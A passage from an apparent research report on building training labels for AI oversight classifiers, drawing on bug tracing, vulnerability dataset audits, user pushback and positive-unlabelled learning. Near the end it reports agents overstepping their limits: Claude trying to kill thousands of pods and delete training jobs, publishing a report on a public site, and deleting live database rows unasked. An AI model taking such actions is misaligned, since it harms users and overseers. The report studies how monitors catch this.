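An agent that can search the whole project has a better chance of tracing bugs that began in another file. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model, GPT-5-mini, five search tools and advice on how to use them. On 1,500 Linux fixes, the agent scored an F1 of 0.75. It found 43% of the introducing commits that were outside the history of the fixed files, compared with 16% for LLM4SZZ. When the fix removed or changed no lines, it found 64% of the introducing commits, compared with 40% for LLM4SZZ. Agents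 have therefore reduced the bias against omissions but not removed it.

Lyu, Shi and colleagues also studied 50 of the tool's errors. In 35 of them, the agent stopped at a plausible related commit, often one that came after the true origin. The agent expressed high confidence in 40 of the 50 wrong answers, so a team that reviewed only its less confident answers would miss most of these errors.

Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code the entire project history and a simple request to find the origin of the bug. They first removed clues that earlier tests had left in. Besides the identifying code, 32 of the 79 messages contained hints such as the author or date of the introducing commit. Without these clues, Claude Code still scored 0.77, ahead of Simple-SZZ-Agent at 0.70. It usually read past commit messages before opening any code and rarely used "git blame".

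In 22 of the 79 cases, at least one of Claude Code's three attempts disagreed with the recorded answer. Kondo and colleagues investigated and concluded that Claude Code was wrong in six cases and the record was wrong in seven. In one of the seven, the bug was in a program's Android code, but the programmer had named a commit that changed only the iOS code. After Kondo and colleagues corrected four answers and removed the other unclear cases, Claude Code scored 0.94 on the remaining 67. That score is probably too high, because they rechecked only the cases where Claude Code had disagreed with the record. If Claude Code and the record had the same wrong answer, Claude Code's answer would still count as correct.

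The other nine disagreements had no clear answer. In four of them, an old commit contained a fault that did no damage until a later commit used the code in a new way, so tests passed before the later commit and failed after it. One could reasonably blame either commit, and the studies do not agree on a rule. Lyu, Shi and colleagues tell their agent to blame the commit that introduced the faulty logic, while the programmers in Rosa and colleagues' data sometimes named the later one.

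For an oversight classifier, the later commit is often the more useful one to label "harmful", since blocking it would have prevented the damage. Meta uses this rule in its incident reviews to find the change that triggered an outage. But the triggering change may look harmless on its own, so a classifier given only the altered lines, without the older code they call, could learn to flag ordinary changes.

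Tracing also supplies test cases for AI code reviewers. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent traces recent security fixes to the commits that introduced the flaws. The agent then applies each fix to the original commit, creating a safe version that keeps the rest of the change. A good reviewer should flag the original and accept the repaired version. Telling these two versions apart is much harder than telling a flawed commit from an unrelated harmless one. The test still depends on the agent finding the right commit, however, and the paper describes automatic attribution as unreliable.

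### Tracing security flaws to AI coding tools

For AI-written code, tracing also requires establishing that an AI tool wrote the commit. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* attempts this for publicly reported vulnerabilities. It collects security advisories and looks for links to the commits that fixed the flaws, searching GitHub when an advisory has none. It runs "git blame" on the files relevant to each flaw and checks the resulting commits for signs of about 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. According to the project's methodology page, a language model then works out what caused the vulnerability and judges whether each commit with these signs introduced it.

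Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the project scanned 46,831 advisories and attributed 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code, 43 of them of high or critical severity. Only 24% of the advisories, roughly 11,200, had a known fix, so the developers could not trace the rest. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the advisories they could trace.

The final check by a language model should remove many wrongly blamed commits. It cannot recover a commit that "git blame" missed, because it examines only the commits that the earlier steps pass on. The project may therefore miss security fixes that only add a check, as SZZ does.

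Missing signatures are probably a larger problem. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code appeared most often mainly because it always signs its commits, whereas code suggestions from GitHub Copilot leave no trace. OpenClaw, a project that Zhao says relies heavily on AI-written code, had more than 300 security advisories, but its programmers had removed most of the signatures, so Zhao's team could confirm only about 20 cases. Extrapolating from projects like OpenClaw, Zhao estimates that the true number of AI-caused vulnerabilities is five to ten times the detected number.

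*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), a much larger survey, confirms that the signatures are uneven. It searched more than 180 million code repositories in several ways and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025. Searching only for Claude Code's bot account would have found 3.3% of them. OpenAI's Codex left traces in only 843 commits, although another dataset contains 814,522 pull requests that it wrote. Projects often squash a pull request's commits into one when they accept it, which can erase the agent's name.

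Signatures can also suggest AI involvement where there was none. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI involvement in security fixes, warns that anyone can write anything in a commit's author field, and that a tool's name may match a person's. An instruction file for an agent shows that a project was ready to use one, not that the agent wrote a particular line. Researchers, including Horikawa, Li and colleagues in *Agent or Human?* (2026), are now trying to recognise agents' work without these clues, but such a detector's mistakes would add further errors to the labels.

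### Does AI-written code introduce more bugs?

The Radar counts vulnerabilities but does not compare them with the amount of code that AI tools and people wrote. Two studies from 2026 make this comparison using SZZ-based methods, and neither finds that agents' code is worse.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 pull requests by five agents with 2,275 by people, all accepted by popular Python projects. They identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "crash", and traced them with a standard version of SZZ. The share that introduced a bug was consistently slightly lower for agents, but the differences were negligible in size and mostly not statistically significant.

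Errors in SZZ could easily hide a real difference. Suppose that 10% of agents' pull requests and 15% of people's introduce bugs, and that SZZ flags half of the pull requests that introduce bugs and a tenth of those that don't. It would then flag 14% of the agents' and 16% of the people's. The people's rate would look only 14% higher than the agents', when it is actually 50% higher. The gap would also shrink if the agents were the worse group. The sample also contains only work that passed human review, so it is weak evidence of the quality of what agents submit.

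Khosravani and Mockus used a simpler measure. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an AI agent had written the previous commit to the same file. They then compared how often this happened with the agent's share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean that the agent's commits came just before bug fixes as often as chance predicts. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, and 0.38 and 0.56 for the open-source coding agents OpenHands and Aider.

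A test on 357 pairs of fixes and files compared this shortcut with line-by-line tracing (SZZ). The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether a person or an AI had written the earlier commit. This is limited evidence that the shortcut is accurate, because SZZ is often wrong and attributed only 1.1% of the cases to AI. A method that labeled every commit as human-written would also have agreed with it about 99% of the time.

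The measure also counts only fixes made by people, so it misses cases where programmers ask an agent to repair its own mistakes. Such cases could be common, since 55% of Claude Code's commits contained words associated with bug fixing, compared with 42% of people's commits in the same projects. People may also tend to fix files they have just been working on themselves, which would lower the ratio even if agents wrote equally buggy code.

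Reverts offer a partial check because a revert normally identifies the commit it undoes, so no tracing is needed. Projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's. In the OpenHands comparison, they reverted 1.4% of the agent's commits and 1.0% of people's. Together, the results don't suggest that agents' accepted code is dramatically worse than people's, but they are too weak to show that it is as good.

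### From commits to agent transcripts

SZZ identifies a commit, but an oversight classifier often has to judge a single action in a long session. A commit may combine dozens of actions, and some harmful actions, such as deleting a database, leave no commit. Session records could help identify these individual actions, but they are still sparse. *Between the Commits* (2026) reports that the 205 projects in the SWE-chat collection have a median of eight logged sessions each, and that 57% of them contain no AI-authored commits.

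Even with a complete transcript, a single bad result may have several causes. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. At step 3, the agent misreads a settings file and concludes that the company keeps backups for 3 days instead of 30. At step 12, it writes a deletion function with the wrong number, and at step 20 it runs the function. The user later restores the lost files and complains.

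Tracing the damage backward, as "git blame" traces a changed line, would lead to step 20. Lyu, Shi and colleagues tell their agent to ask whether the bug would exist without a given commit, but that question does not single out one step here, because removing any one of the misreading, the faulty function and the command would have saved the backups.

Bugs with several origins are hard to trace even in ordinary software. The Linux fixes that Lyu, Shi and colleagues used have an average of 1.04 bug-introducing commits each, and the Apache fixes have 1.46. Their agent usually identifies only one, which helps explain why it found 71% of the bug-introducing commits in Linux but only 45% in the Apache projects.

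The best step to label depends on what the classifier is for. A classifier that blocks dangerous commands should learn from step 20, the last point when it could have saved the backups. It would also need to see the settings file, because the user did want old backups deleted. A classifier that reviews code should learn from step 12. Labelling step 3 "harmful" would be risky in either case, since reading a settings file is harmless and the agent's mistake was what it concluded from the file.

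## Corrected outputs that were not harmful

A correction shows only that someone wanted the output to be different. People change harmless outputs because they prefer another style, because their needs have changed or because they are tidying up, and a fix for a real problem often changes harmless parts nearby. Security researchers have measured the problem by rereading functions (named blocks of code) labeled "vulnerable" because a security fix changed them. For Devign, one of the two most widely used datasets, three teams found that 80%, 47% and 24% of these labels were right. Only about a quarter of later changes to code written by AI agents fix a defect.

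### Changes that repair nothing

In the backup program from the previous section, commit C fixed a mistake by changing 3 back to 30. Suppose that a year later a new contract requires the company to keep backups for 90 days, and a programmer changes 30 to 90. The two commits look alike because each replaces one number on the same line, but the second meets a requirement that did not exist when the line was written. A program that counts every later change as a correction would wrongly label the 30 "harmful".

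Requiring a bug report does not reliably exclude such cases, because people file many other requests as bugs. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, read more than 7,000 reports from five open-source Java projects. About a third of the reports filed as bugs had led to something other than a bug fix, such as a new feature, better documentation or reorganised code. On average, 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug. The share of misfiled reports was even higher in the Apache projects from the previous section.

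Even when the report describes a real bug, the fix may be tangled with unrelated changes. A programmer repairing one line may also rename a variable, delete an old comment and finish a half-written feature in the same commit. *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (Herzig and Zeller, 2013) found that up to 15% of bug fixes in five Java projects combined separate tasks, and estimated that at least 16.6% of source files were wrongly associated with bug reports as a result.

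The problem appears much larger when measured line by line. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold et al., 2022) had four people label each changed line and accepted a label if at least three agreed. Only 17% to 32% of the changes in bug-fixing commits helped to fix the bug. Much of the rest lay outside the program itself, in places such as tests. Among changes to the program's own code, 66% to 87% helped. Ignoring test and documentation files therefore removes most of the lines that did not help fix the bug, but 13% to 34% of the remaining lines still did not help. The labellers also actively disagreed about 11% of the lines, so even careful reading cannot settle every case.

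### Audits of functions labelled "vulnerable"

To build most datasets of vulnerable code, researchers find a commit that fixed a security flaw and label the earlier version of every function it changed "vulnerable". Suppose a function copies data without checking that the data fits, and ten other functions call it. The fix adds an input for the size of the available space, so all ten callers must change to supply that size. Researchers would then label all eleven functions "vulnerable", although only one contained the flaw.

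*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) tested labels from three real-world datasets, each based on fixes collected in a different way. Big-Vul was built from fixes linked in public vulnerability records. Devign's were chosen by searching commit messages for security-related words and having experts review the commits. For D2A, a tool looked for suspicious code, and a flaw counted as real if the tool's warning disappeared after a bug fix. Two researchers examined 70 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each dataset. The labels were right for 54% of the functions from Big-Vul, 80% from Devign and 29% from D2A. They were right for all 70 from Juliet, a collection of invented examples, because its makers wrote each one to contain a particular flaw.

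Nearly half of the errors in Big-Vul came from identifying the wrong commit as the fix. This problem was worst for the Chromium browser, which supplies 36% of the dataset's vulnerable functions. In the remaining errors, a real fix had changed code that was not vulnerable. Some of these changes were unrelated to the flaw. Others supported the repair without touching the vulnerable code, for example by rewriting a harmless setting so that nobody would confuse it with the dangerous one. Croft and colleagues found that correct labels usually came from small fixes with a single, well-defined purpose.

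D2A's errors had a different source. More than 97% of its warnings belonged to the tool's least reliable class, and most of the commits it treated as security fixes were not security fixes. For example, a commit that mentions "memory" may have nothing to do with unsafe use of memory. A team supervising AI agents could make the same mistake by assuming that an edit removed a danger because an automatic alert stopped afterwards, when the alert may have been false from the start.

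The makers of other datasets carried out stricter audits. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DIVERSEVUL*, checked 50 functions from their own dataset and 50 from a mixture of three older ones. They found 60% of the labels right in DiverseVul but only 25% in Big-Vul. The Big-Vul figure apparently rests on about 32 functions, so the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 13% and 42%. Chen and colleagues sorted the wrong labels into three kinds:

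| Why the label was wrong | Big-Vul | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|
| The function was only one part of a flaw spread over several functions | 16% | 10% |
| The function was safe but had to change to match the repair | 9% | 12% |
| The change had nothing to do with the flaw | 50% | 18% |

The last kind includes changes to nothing but spaces and line breaks, which account for 4% of all the "vulnerable" labels sampled from DiverseVul.

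A year later, several of the same researchers audited Devign in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024). Three people judged each of 50 functions and decided by majority vote. Only 24% of Devign's labels were right, although Chen and colleagues had described them as high quality. For SVEN, whose makers had checked individual functions by hand, 94% of the labels were right. But SVEN has only 803 vulnerable functions and covers nine kinds of weakness.

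Ding and colleagues also built their own dataset, PrimeVul, and left out doubtful cases instead of inspecting them all. They labeled a function vulnerable if it was the only one the security fix changed, or if the experts' description in the public vulnerability record pointed to it. The labels were right 86% of the time under the first rule and 92% under the second.

Finally, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of three datasets, which took two researchers more than 150 hours. The table combines the results of all the audits, showing the percentage of "vulnerable" labels that the auditors considered right.

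| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 54 | 25 | – | 39 |
| Devign | 80 | – | 24 | 47 |
| D2A | 29 | – | – | – |
| DiverseVul | – | 60 | – | 65 |
| SVEN | – | – | 94 | – |
| PrimeVul, only function changed | – | – | 86 | – |
| PrimeVul, function identified from the record | – | – | 92 | – |

### How Devign can be both 80% and 24% right

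The three results for Devign differ by more than chance would explain. Their 95% intervals are roughly 69% to 88%, 38% to 57% and 14% to 37%, which do not overlap.

Part of the answer is that the auditors define a correct label differently. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported flaw. They accepted functions that call a vulnerable function and counted ambiguous cases as correct. Ding and colleagues accepted a function only if it was a security risk by itself. In one of their examples, attackers could overload a program by making it receive messages repeatedly. The fix also changed a function that only shifts some values, and they judged that function safe.

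For Big-Vul, the difference in definitions explains most of the gap. Chen and colleagues accepted 25% of the functions. Adding those that held part of a flaw (16%) and those that changed to match the repair (9%) brings the total to 50%, close to the 54% in the more lenient audit.

For Devign, Ding and colleagues found that 18% of the functions held part of a larger flaw and that none had changed merely to match a repair, so the same lenient count would reach only 42%. The other 58% had nothing to do with security, usually because the whole commit was about something else. One commit message read "remove ad-hoc leak checking code", and other commits moved code or made it work on another operating system. Croft and colleagues put only 11 of their 70 functions in comparable categories.

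So the two teams mostly disagreed about whether the commits were security fixes, probably because Devign does not link its commits to public vulnerability records. An auditor has little to go on except the commit and its message, and one who treats most memory problems as security problems will accept many more commits as security fixes. Croft and colleagues checked only functions labelled "vulnerable", although Risse and colleagues suggest the disagreement arose because the lenient audit also covered functions labelled "secure".

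Devign's experts had also judged whole commits, and the rule then applied each judgement to every function in the commit. Labelling every action in a failed session "harmful" would repeat that mistake.

A classifier that blocks actions automatically needs the strict definition, but one that sends suspicious code to a human reviewer can be useful even if it flags a function near the dangerous one, because the reviewer will check the surrounding code. In either case, a label accuracy figure means little unless the auditors explain what they counted as harm. Auditors who share a definition still disagree on some cases. In the audit by Risse and colleagues, the two researchers initially agreed on 82% of the functions.

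### Code that is dangerous only in context

Risse and colleagues then asked whether anyone could recognise the real flaws from the function alone. One function in DiverseVul divides by a number that its caller supplies. If the number is zero, the program crashes, which an attacker could exploit. The function is safe if every caller checks for zero first, but a reader would have to look at the callers to know whether they do.

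All 151 functions that the auditors had confirmed as vulnerable were dangerous only in the context of the surrounding program. In most cases, the danger depended on the values the function received or on what another function did. The auditors also tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each of 90 functions labelled "secure" dangerous, and they succeeded with 82.

The second result shows that one cannot prove a function safe by examining it alone, not that 82 of the 90 were risky in practice. Almost any function that does not check its input will fail if one invents a hostile enough caller. A classifier might still make useful guesses, since a function that omits a check is more suspect than one that includes it. However, Risse and colleagues showed that a high score does not prove that a classifier has learned even this much. A simple model given only the word counts of each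 function, not the word order, had an F1 score of 0.86 on Big-Vul, compared with 0.96 for the best published method. This shortcut worked much less well on DiverseVul, where the simple model scored 0.11 against 0.48.

The same problem arises when a classifier is given an AI agent's action without the rest of the session. Suppose an agent runs a command that overwrites the history of a branch, a separate line of work on the same code. In one session, the user created the branch an hour ago and asked for a clean history. In another, five colleagues are working on the branch and lose their commits. Only the second user complains, so both correction labels are right. But if the training data contains only the command, the same text is labelled "harmful" once and "safe" once, and the classifier cannot learn to tell the two cases apart.

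The classifier would need the user's request and some sign of who owned the branch. The example lacks this information, so better labels would not help here. The request alone is often not enough, since Anthropic's classifier receives it and still sometimes misjudges what the user has agreed to.

Context also affects which component is at fault. Programmers can often repair a flaw either in a function or in the code that calls it, so the location of the repair does not prove where the fault lay. The auditors handled this by always attributing the fault to the called function. Someone labelling an agent's work faces a similar choice when the agent uses a tool that deletes files without asking for confirmation. If the team then adds a confirmation step to the tool, a program that traces corrections will attribute the fault to the tool, although the agent also chose to call it.

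### What users of coding agents push back against

The frequent pushback in SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions, is often not about harm. Baumann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pushback, and harmless work can provoke all of them:

| Kind | What it includes | Example of a message | Why the output may be harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplying missing information, pointing out a mistake or changing the requirements | "on second thought, skip the tests" | The user changed the request |
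| Rejection | Refusing or undoing the agent's work without explaining what was wrong | "put it back the way it was" | The work may function but be unwanted |
| Failure report | Reporting an error or a failed test | "I get a 404 now" | The code may be broken but do no damage |

A failure report is the best evidence of a real fault, and a correction often shows what the fault was. A rejection is the least informative because it includes no reason. Baumann and colleagues do not report how much of the pushback was of each kind, so we cannot estimate from their results how much of it concerned faults.

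Other results from the same data suggest that much of the pushback is ordinary steering. A language model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. That share is probably too high, because the logs omit sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. Still, users who objected in nearly half of all turns usually got roughly what they wanted. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and asks for precise adjustments.

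Hard interruptions are also ambiguous. Of the turns that users cut short, 14.7% ended just after the agent had finished a plan and before it had changed any code. The user may have spotted a dangerous step or may have preferred another approach.

The rate of pushback also depends on the subject, reaching 74% for prompts about the visual parts of a program, such as page layouts. Agents may be worse at this work, but people also have strong opinions about how things should look. A classifier trained on pushback could learn that page layouts are dangerous. It might learn much less about database commands, whose effects users can't immediately see.

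Sorting the messages automatically adds more errors. The language model that Baumann and colleagues used correctly identified whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, and chose the right category in 67. Two people agreed on the category 89% of the time, so the task is hard for the model but clear enough for people to mostly agree. Baumann and colleagues instructed the model, when uncertain, to lean toward pushback if a message contained words such as "undo" or "wrong". This rule is sensible for finding friction, but a team looking for harm would have to filter the results again.

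### What happens to agents' code after people accept it

People keep changing an agent's code long after the session ends. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. Over at least five months, someone changed or deleted about a fifth of the agents' lines and a quarter of the people's.

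To find out why, the researchers had three language models classify the 5,303 commits that made these changes, and labelled 618 of them by hand to measure the models' mistakes. After adjusting for those mistakes, they estimated that about 24% of the commits fixed a defect. The figure was almost the same for agents' and people's code. Most of the other commits adapted the code to new needs or improved it.

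If a team labelled every modified line "harmful", most of those labels would therefore probably be wrong. The share of correct labels may be even lower than the 24% estimate, which counts commits rather than lines. A commit that fixes a defect can also change lines that were never at fault, and many of the defects were presumably minor.

A set of keyword rules mislabelled one commit as a defect fix because its message, which began "fix: update PHP SDK code style", contained the word "fix". The commit changed 128 lines written by the coding agent Devin, but in 111 of them it altered only names, values or formatting. Two of the three language models correctly classified it as a style improvement.

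The keyword rules made this mistake often. They labeled between 31% and 36% of the commits as defect fixes, depending on who had written the code. In 584 cases, they labeled a commit as a defect fix when all three language models agreed on one of two other purposes. The reverse happened in only 57. The rules scored 0.38 against the human labels, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language models scored about 0.7, roughly the same as two people compared with each other. Language models are therefore a good replacement for keyword rules here, but the score also means that people often disagree about why a change was made.

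Some apparent changes never happened. One common method tracks a line by its position in a file. When Rahman and colleagues checked this method by hand, only 36% of the modifications it reported were real. The errors usually occurred because a line had moved or its file had been renamed. Tracking the line itself, wherever it moved, was right 99% of the time.

Automated changes can also be mistaken for human judgement. Projects often include code copied from elsewhere or generated by a program, and replace it wholesale when a new version appears. When the researchers kept such files in the data, the share of people's lines that had been modified rose from 25% to 46.5%. Most of the extra lines came from a single file, which a program had rebuilt without anyone deciding that its thousands of lines were bad.

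### The dispute over chatbot feedback

For chatbots, the user's next message usually serves as the substitute for a correction. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, call it a noisy learning signal, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) blame biased evaluation instead.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as negative feedback. Both teams use categories that Don-Yehiya and colleagues introduced in 2024. Negative feedback includes telling the chatbot it was wrong, but also rephrasing a request or asking for more information. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative because the first answer did not fully satisfy the user. Under this definition, feedback makes up more than half of what users write later in a conversation, but few of those messages describe harm.

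Detecting the feedback is difficult too. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, then asked GPT-4o-mini to do the same. About 61% of the messages it identified as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, and a current one would probably do better.

Earlier work had trained models to give more answers like those that users praised and fewer like those they criticised. Liu and colleagues found that this can make a model worse. They also had a stronger model rewrite each criticised answer to address the user's complaint, then trained a model on the rewritten answers. This helped on MTBench, which has short questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

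In another experiment, they used a reward model, a program that scores answers, to compare chatbots' original answers with the revised answers they gave after a complaint. The reward model scored the revised answer higher 58% of the time when it could see the complaint, but only 25% of the time when it saw only the original question.

This result has two possible explanations. The reward model may have judged poorly and missed a weakness that the complaint revealed, which would support the argument about biased evaluation. Or the original answer may have been a good response to the question as asked, and the user then wanted something new. In that case the complaint, like the contract change from 30 days to 90, is no evidence against the first answer. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, and each is probably true of some conversations. To tell them apart, someone would have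 to read a sample of complaints and decide whether the original request had already called for what the user wanted.

Even if the evaluation was biased, feedback that makes a chatbot more helpful is not necessarily a good label for harm. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users who were trying to get past a model's safety rules thanked it when it complied and encouraged it to continue. A classifier trained on users' reactions would label those answers as safe.

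## Harmful outputs that nobody corrected

Evidence from coding agents, code review and medicine suggests that people notice and report some kinds of harm far more often than others. Correction labels don't distinguish kinds of output that are rarely harmful from kinds that are rarely corrected, so a classifier trained on them may rate a hidden danger below a smaller but more obvious one. A simple adjustment could repair the classifier's scores if people missed every kind of harm equally often.

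### What the classifier learns

Let x stand for everything the classifier sees about an output, such as a command and the user's request. As before, H means that the output is harmful and C that someone later corrected it. The chance of a correction has two parts:

P(C | x) = P(C | H, x) × P(H | x) + P(C | not H, x) × P(not H | x)

The second part covers corrections of harmless outputs, the subject of the previous section. To isolate the effect of missed harm, suppose that people never correct a harmless output, so that this part is zero. If we write e(x) for the correction probability, P(C | H, x), the formula becomes:

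P(C | x) = e(x) × P(H | x)

Developers want the classifier to estimate P(H | x), the probability of harm. But their labels record only corrections, so it learns to estimate P(H | x) multiplied by the probability that a harmful output is corrected. Collecting more labels of the same kind improves the estimate of this product, not of the true probability of harm.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions with visible effects, such as deleting project files, and 1,000 with effects that are easy to miss, such as changing who can read a stored document.

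| | Visible actions | Quiet actions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions | 200 | 500 |
| P(H \| x), the probability of harm | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| e(x), the correction probability | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Corrected actions | 120 | 25 |
| P(C \| x), the score the classifier learns | 0.12 | 0.025 |

The quiet actions are two and a half times as likely to be harmful, but the classifier scores them about a fifth as high. If a team had time to review 1,000 actions and chose those with the highest scores, it would find 200 harmful ones instead of 500.

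The order reverses here because people are 12 times as likely to correct a visible harm as a quiet one, and any ratio above 2.5 would have reversed it. The reversal can't be predicted from the average correction probability. People corrected 145 of the 700 harmful actions, or 21%, which is close to the 25% in the report's running example.

### The simple case: people miss every kind of harm equally often

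Machine-learning researchers call this problem positive-unlabelled learning. Some positive examples are labelled, and the rest of the data could be positive or negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A missing diagnosis doesn't show that the patient is healthy, because the patient may never have seen a doctor. Many people, for example, have diabetes without knowing it.

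Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assumed that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, so that e(x) is the same number, c, for every x. The product is then c × P(H | x), and dividing the classifier's score by c gives the probability of harm. If people correct a quarter of all harmful outputs, a score of 0.10 means a 40% chance of harm.

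A team that only wants to rank outputs for review can skip the division, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order. Missing corrections would then leave the team with fewer training examples but wouldn't bias the ranking.

The team must know c to divide by it, and Elkan and Noto showed how to estimate it. The team sets aside some corrected outputs and averages the classifier's scores for them. These outputs are certainly harmful, so if the classifier can recognise that, each score should be about c. In a test on artificial data, Elkan and Noto labelled 20% of 500 positive points and mixed the rest with 1,000 negative ones. They estimated c as 19.3% from only 20 labelled points.

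The estimate works only if harmful and harmless outputs look different to the classifier. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) calls this the strongest of the assumptions that researchers use to estimate c. Suppose that 40% of a set of identical commands are harmful, and that people correct a quarter of those. Every command then gets a score of 0.10, so the method estimates c as 0.10 instead of 0.25. Dividing each score by 0.10 gives every command a 100% probability of being harmful, instead of 40%. AI agents do issue commands that are harmful only in some situations. In the previous section, overwriting a branch's history was harmless in one session and destructive in the other.

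### When the correction probability varies

In the example of visible and quiet actions, dividing by the average correction probability, about 0.21, still leaves the two groups in the wrong order. The score of the visible actions rises to 0.58, although only 20% are harmful, and the score of the quiet actions rises to 0.12, although half are harmful.

If the team knew how often people correct each kind of harmful action, it could recover the true counts of harmful and harmless actions by weighting the examples, as Bekker and colleagues do. People correct one in 20 harmful quiet actions, so each corrected one represents 20 harmful actions, 19 of which are labeled "safe". The method therefore counts each corrected action as 20 harmful examples and subtracts 19 from the safe examples. The 25 corrected quiet actions then count as 500 harmful ones, and the 975 uncorrected ones shrink to 500 harmless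 ones, which matches the table.

Usually nobody knows these probabilities, and they cannot be estimated from the labels alone. A score of 0.025 could mean that half of the actions are harmful and people correct 5% of the harm, or that 5% are harmful and people correct half. Both cases produce the same labels, so more training data of this kind would not show which is true.

Bekker and colleagues explain that the solution is to assume that the correction probability depends on fewer features than harm does. If it depended only on session length, a team could group actions by session length and estimate c separately for each group. This assumption is often doubtful for AI outputs, because the kind of harm also affects how easily people notice it. For example, a command that changes access permissions is dangerous and hard to notice for much the same reason.

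A classifier trained on corrections can still rank outputs correctly when the probability of correction varies. Bekker and Davis describe a case in which people are more likely to label clearer positive examples. Suppose one group of outputs is harmful 90% of the time and people correct 80% of the harm, while another is harmful 50% of the time and people correct 20%. The scores are 0.72 and 0.10, which exaggerates the difference but keeps the right order. So correction labels can rank outputs well if the most dangerous ones are also the most obvious, but they fail when a serious danger is hard to see.

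Researchers regard a constant correction probability as the exception. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) calls the assumption unlikely to hold in many situations. In the experiments in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), wrongly assuming a constant probability severely hurt the classifiers' performance. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, current alternatives also have weaknesses, because they either have to estimate each example's probability of being labelled or make assumptions that are too restrictive.

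### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic measured part of the correction probability directly in a study of paid testers, 13.6% of whom refused a planted dangerous command. It then gave the same 1,053 commands to its auto mode classifier, which blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused. If Anthropic had used the testers' refusals as correction labels, it would have labelled 910 dangerous commands "safe" and counted 800 correct blocks as false alarms.

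The refusal rate also fell by more than two thirds as sessions grew longer, although the danger of the commands had not changed. A classifier trained on the refusals could learn to treat a late command as much less risky than an early one if it had any clue to the session's length, such as the amount of earlier conversation it could see.

The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them, though not on what. Real users may still be more careful, because they have their own projects to protect. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but the approval rate alone doesn't show that. If 2% of actions are harmful, as in the running example, a user who refused every harmful action and about 1% of the others would also approve 97%.

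Other data from real sessions give better evidence that users miss serious harm in their own projects. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but users' approval did not stop all serious harm.

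Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably harmless and just not what the user wanted. Still, the difference suggests that users are more likely to catch a mistake visible in a plan than one that first appears in a command.

Many commands run without a person reviewing them first. As of June 2026, half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, so nearly all corrections in those sessions have to come after the damage is done.

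Refusal at a prompt is only the first chance to correct an action, so 13.6% is not the full correction probability. Let r be the chance that a user refuses a harmful action, and d the chance that someone discovers and corrects it later if the user approves it. Then:

e = r + (1 − r) × d

When r is 13.6%, a harm that people later discover half the time has a 57% chance of being corrected, and one that they discover 2% of the time has a 15% chance. Later discovery therefore raises the average chance of correction but also widens the gap between harms that are easy to notice and those that are not.

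Two actions that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic show that some harms are easier to notice than others. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. People would almost certainly have noticed the missing jobs. In the other, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The user would have had a working link to the report and might never have learned that outsiders could read it.

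### Errors that careful reviewers miss

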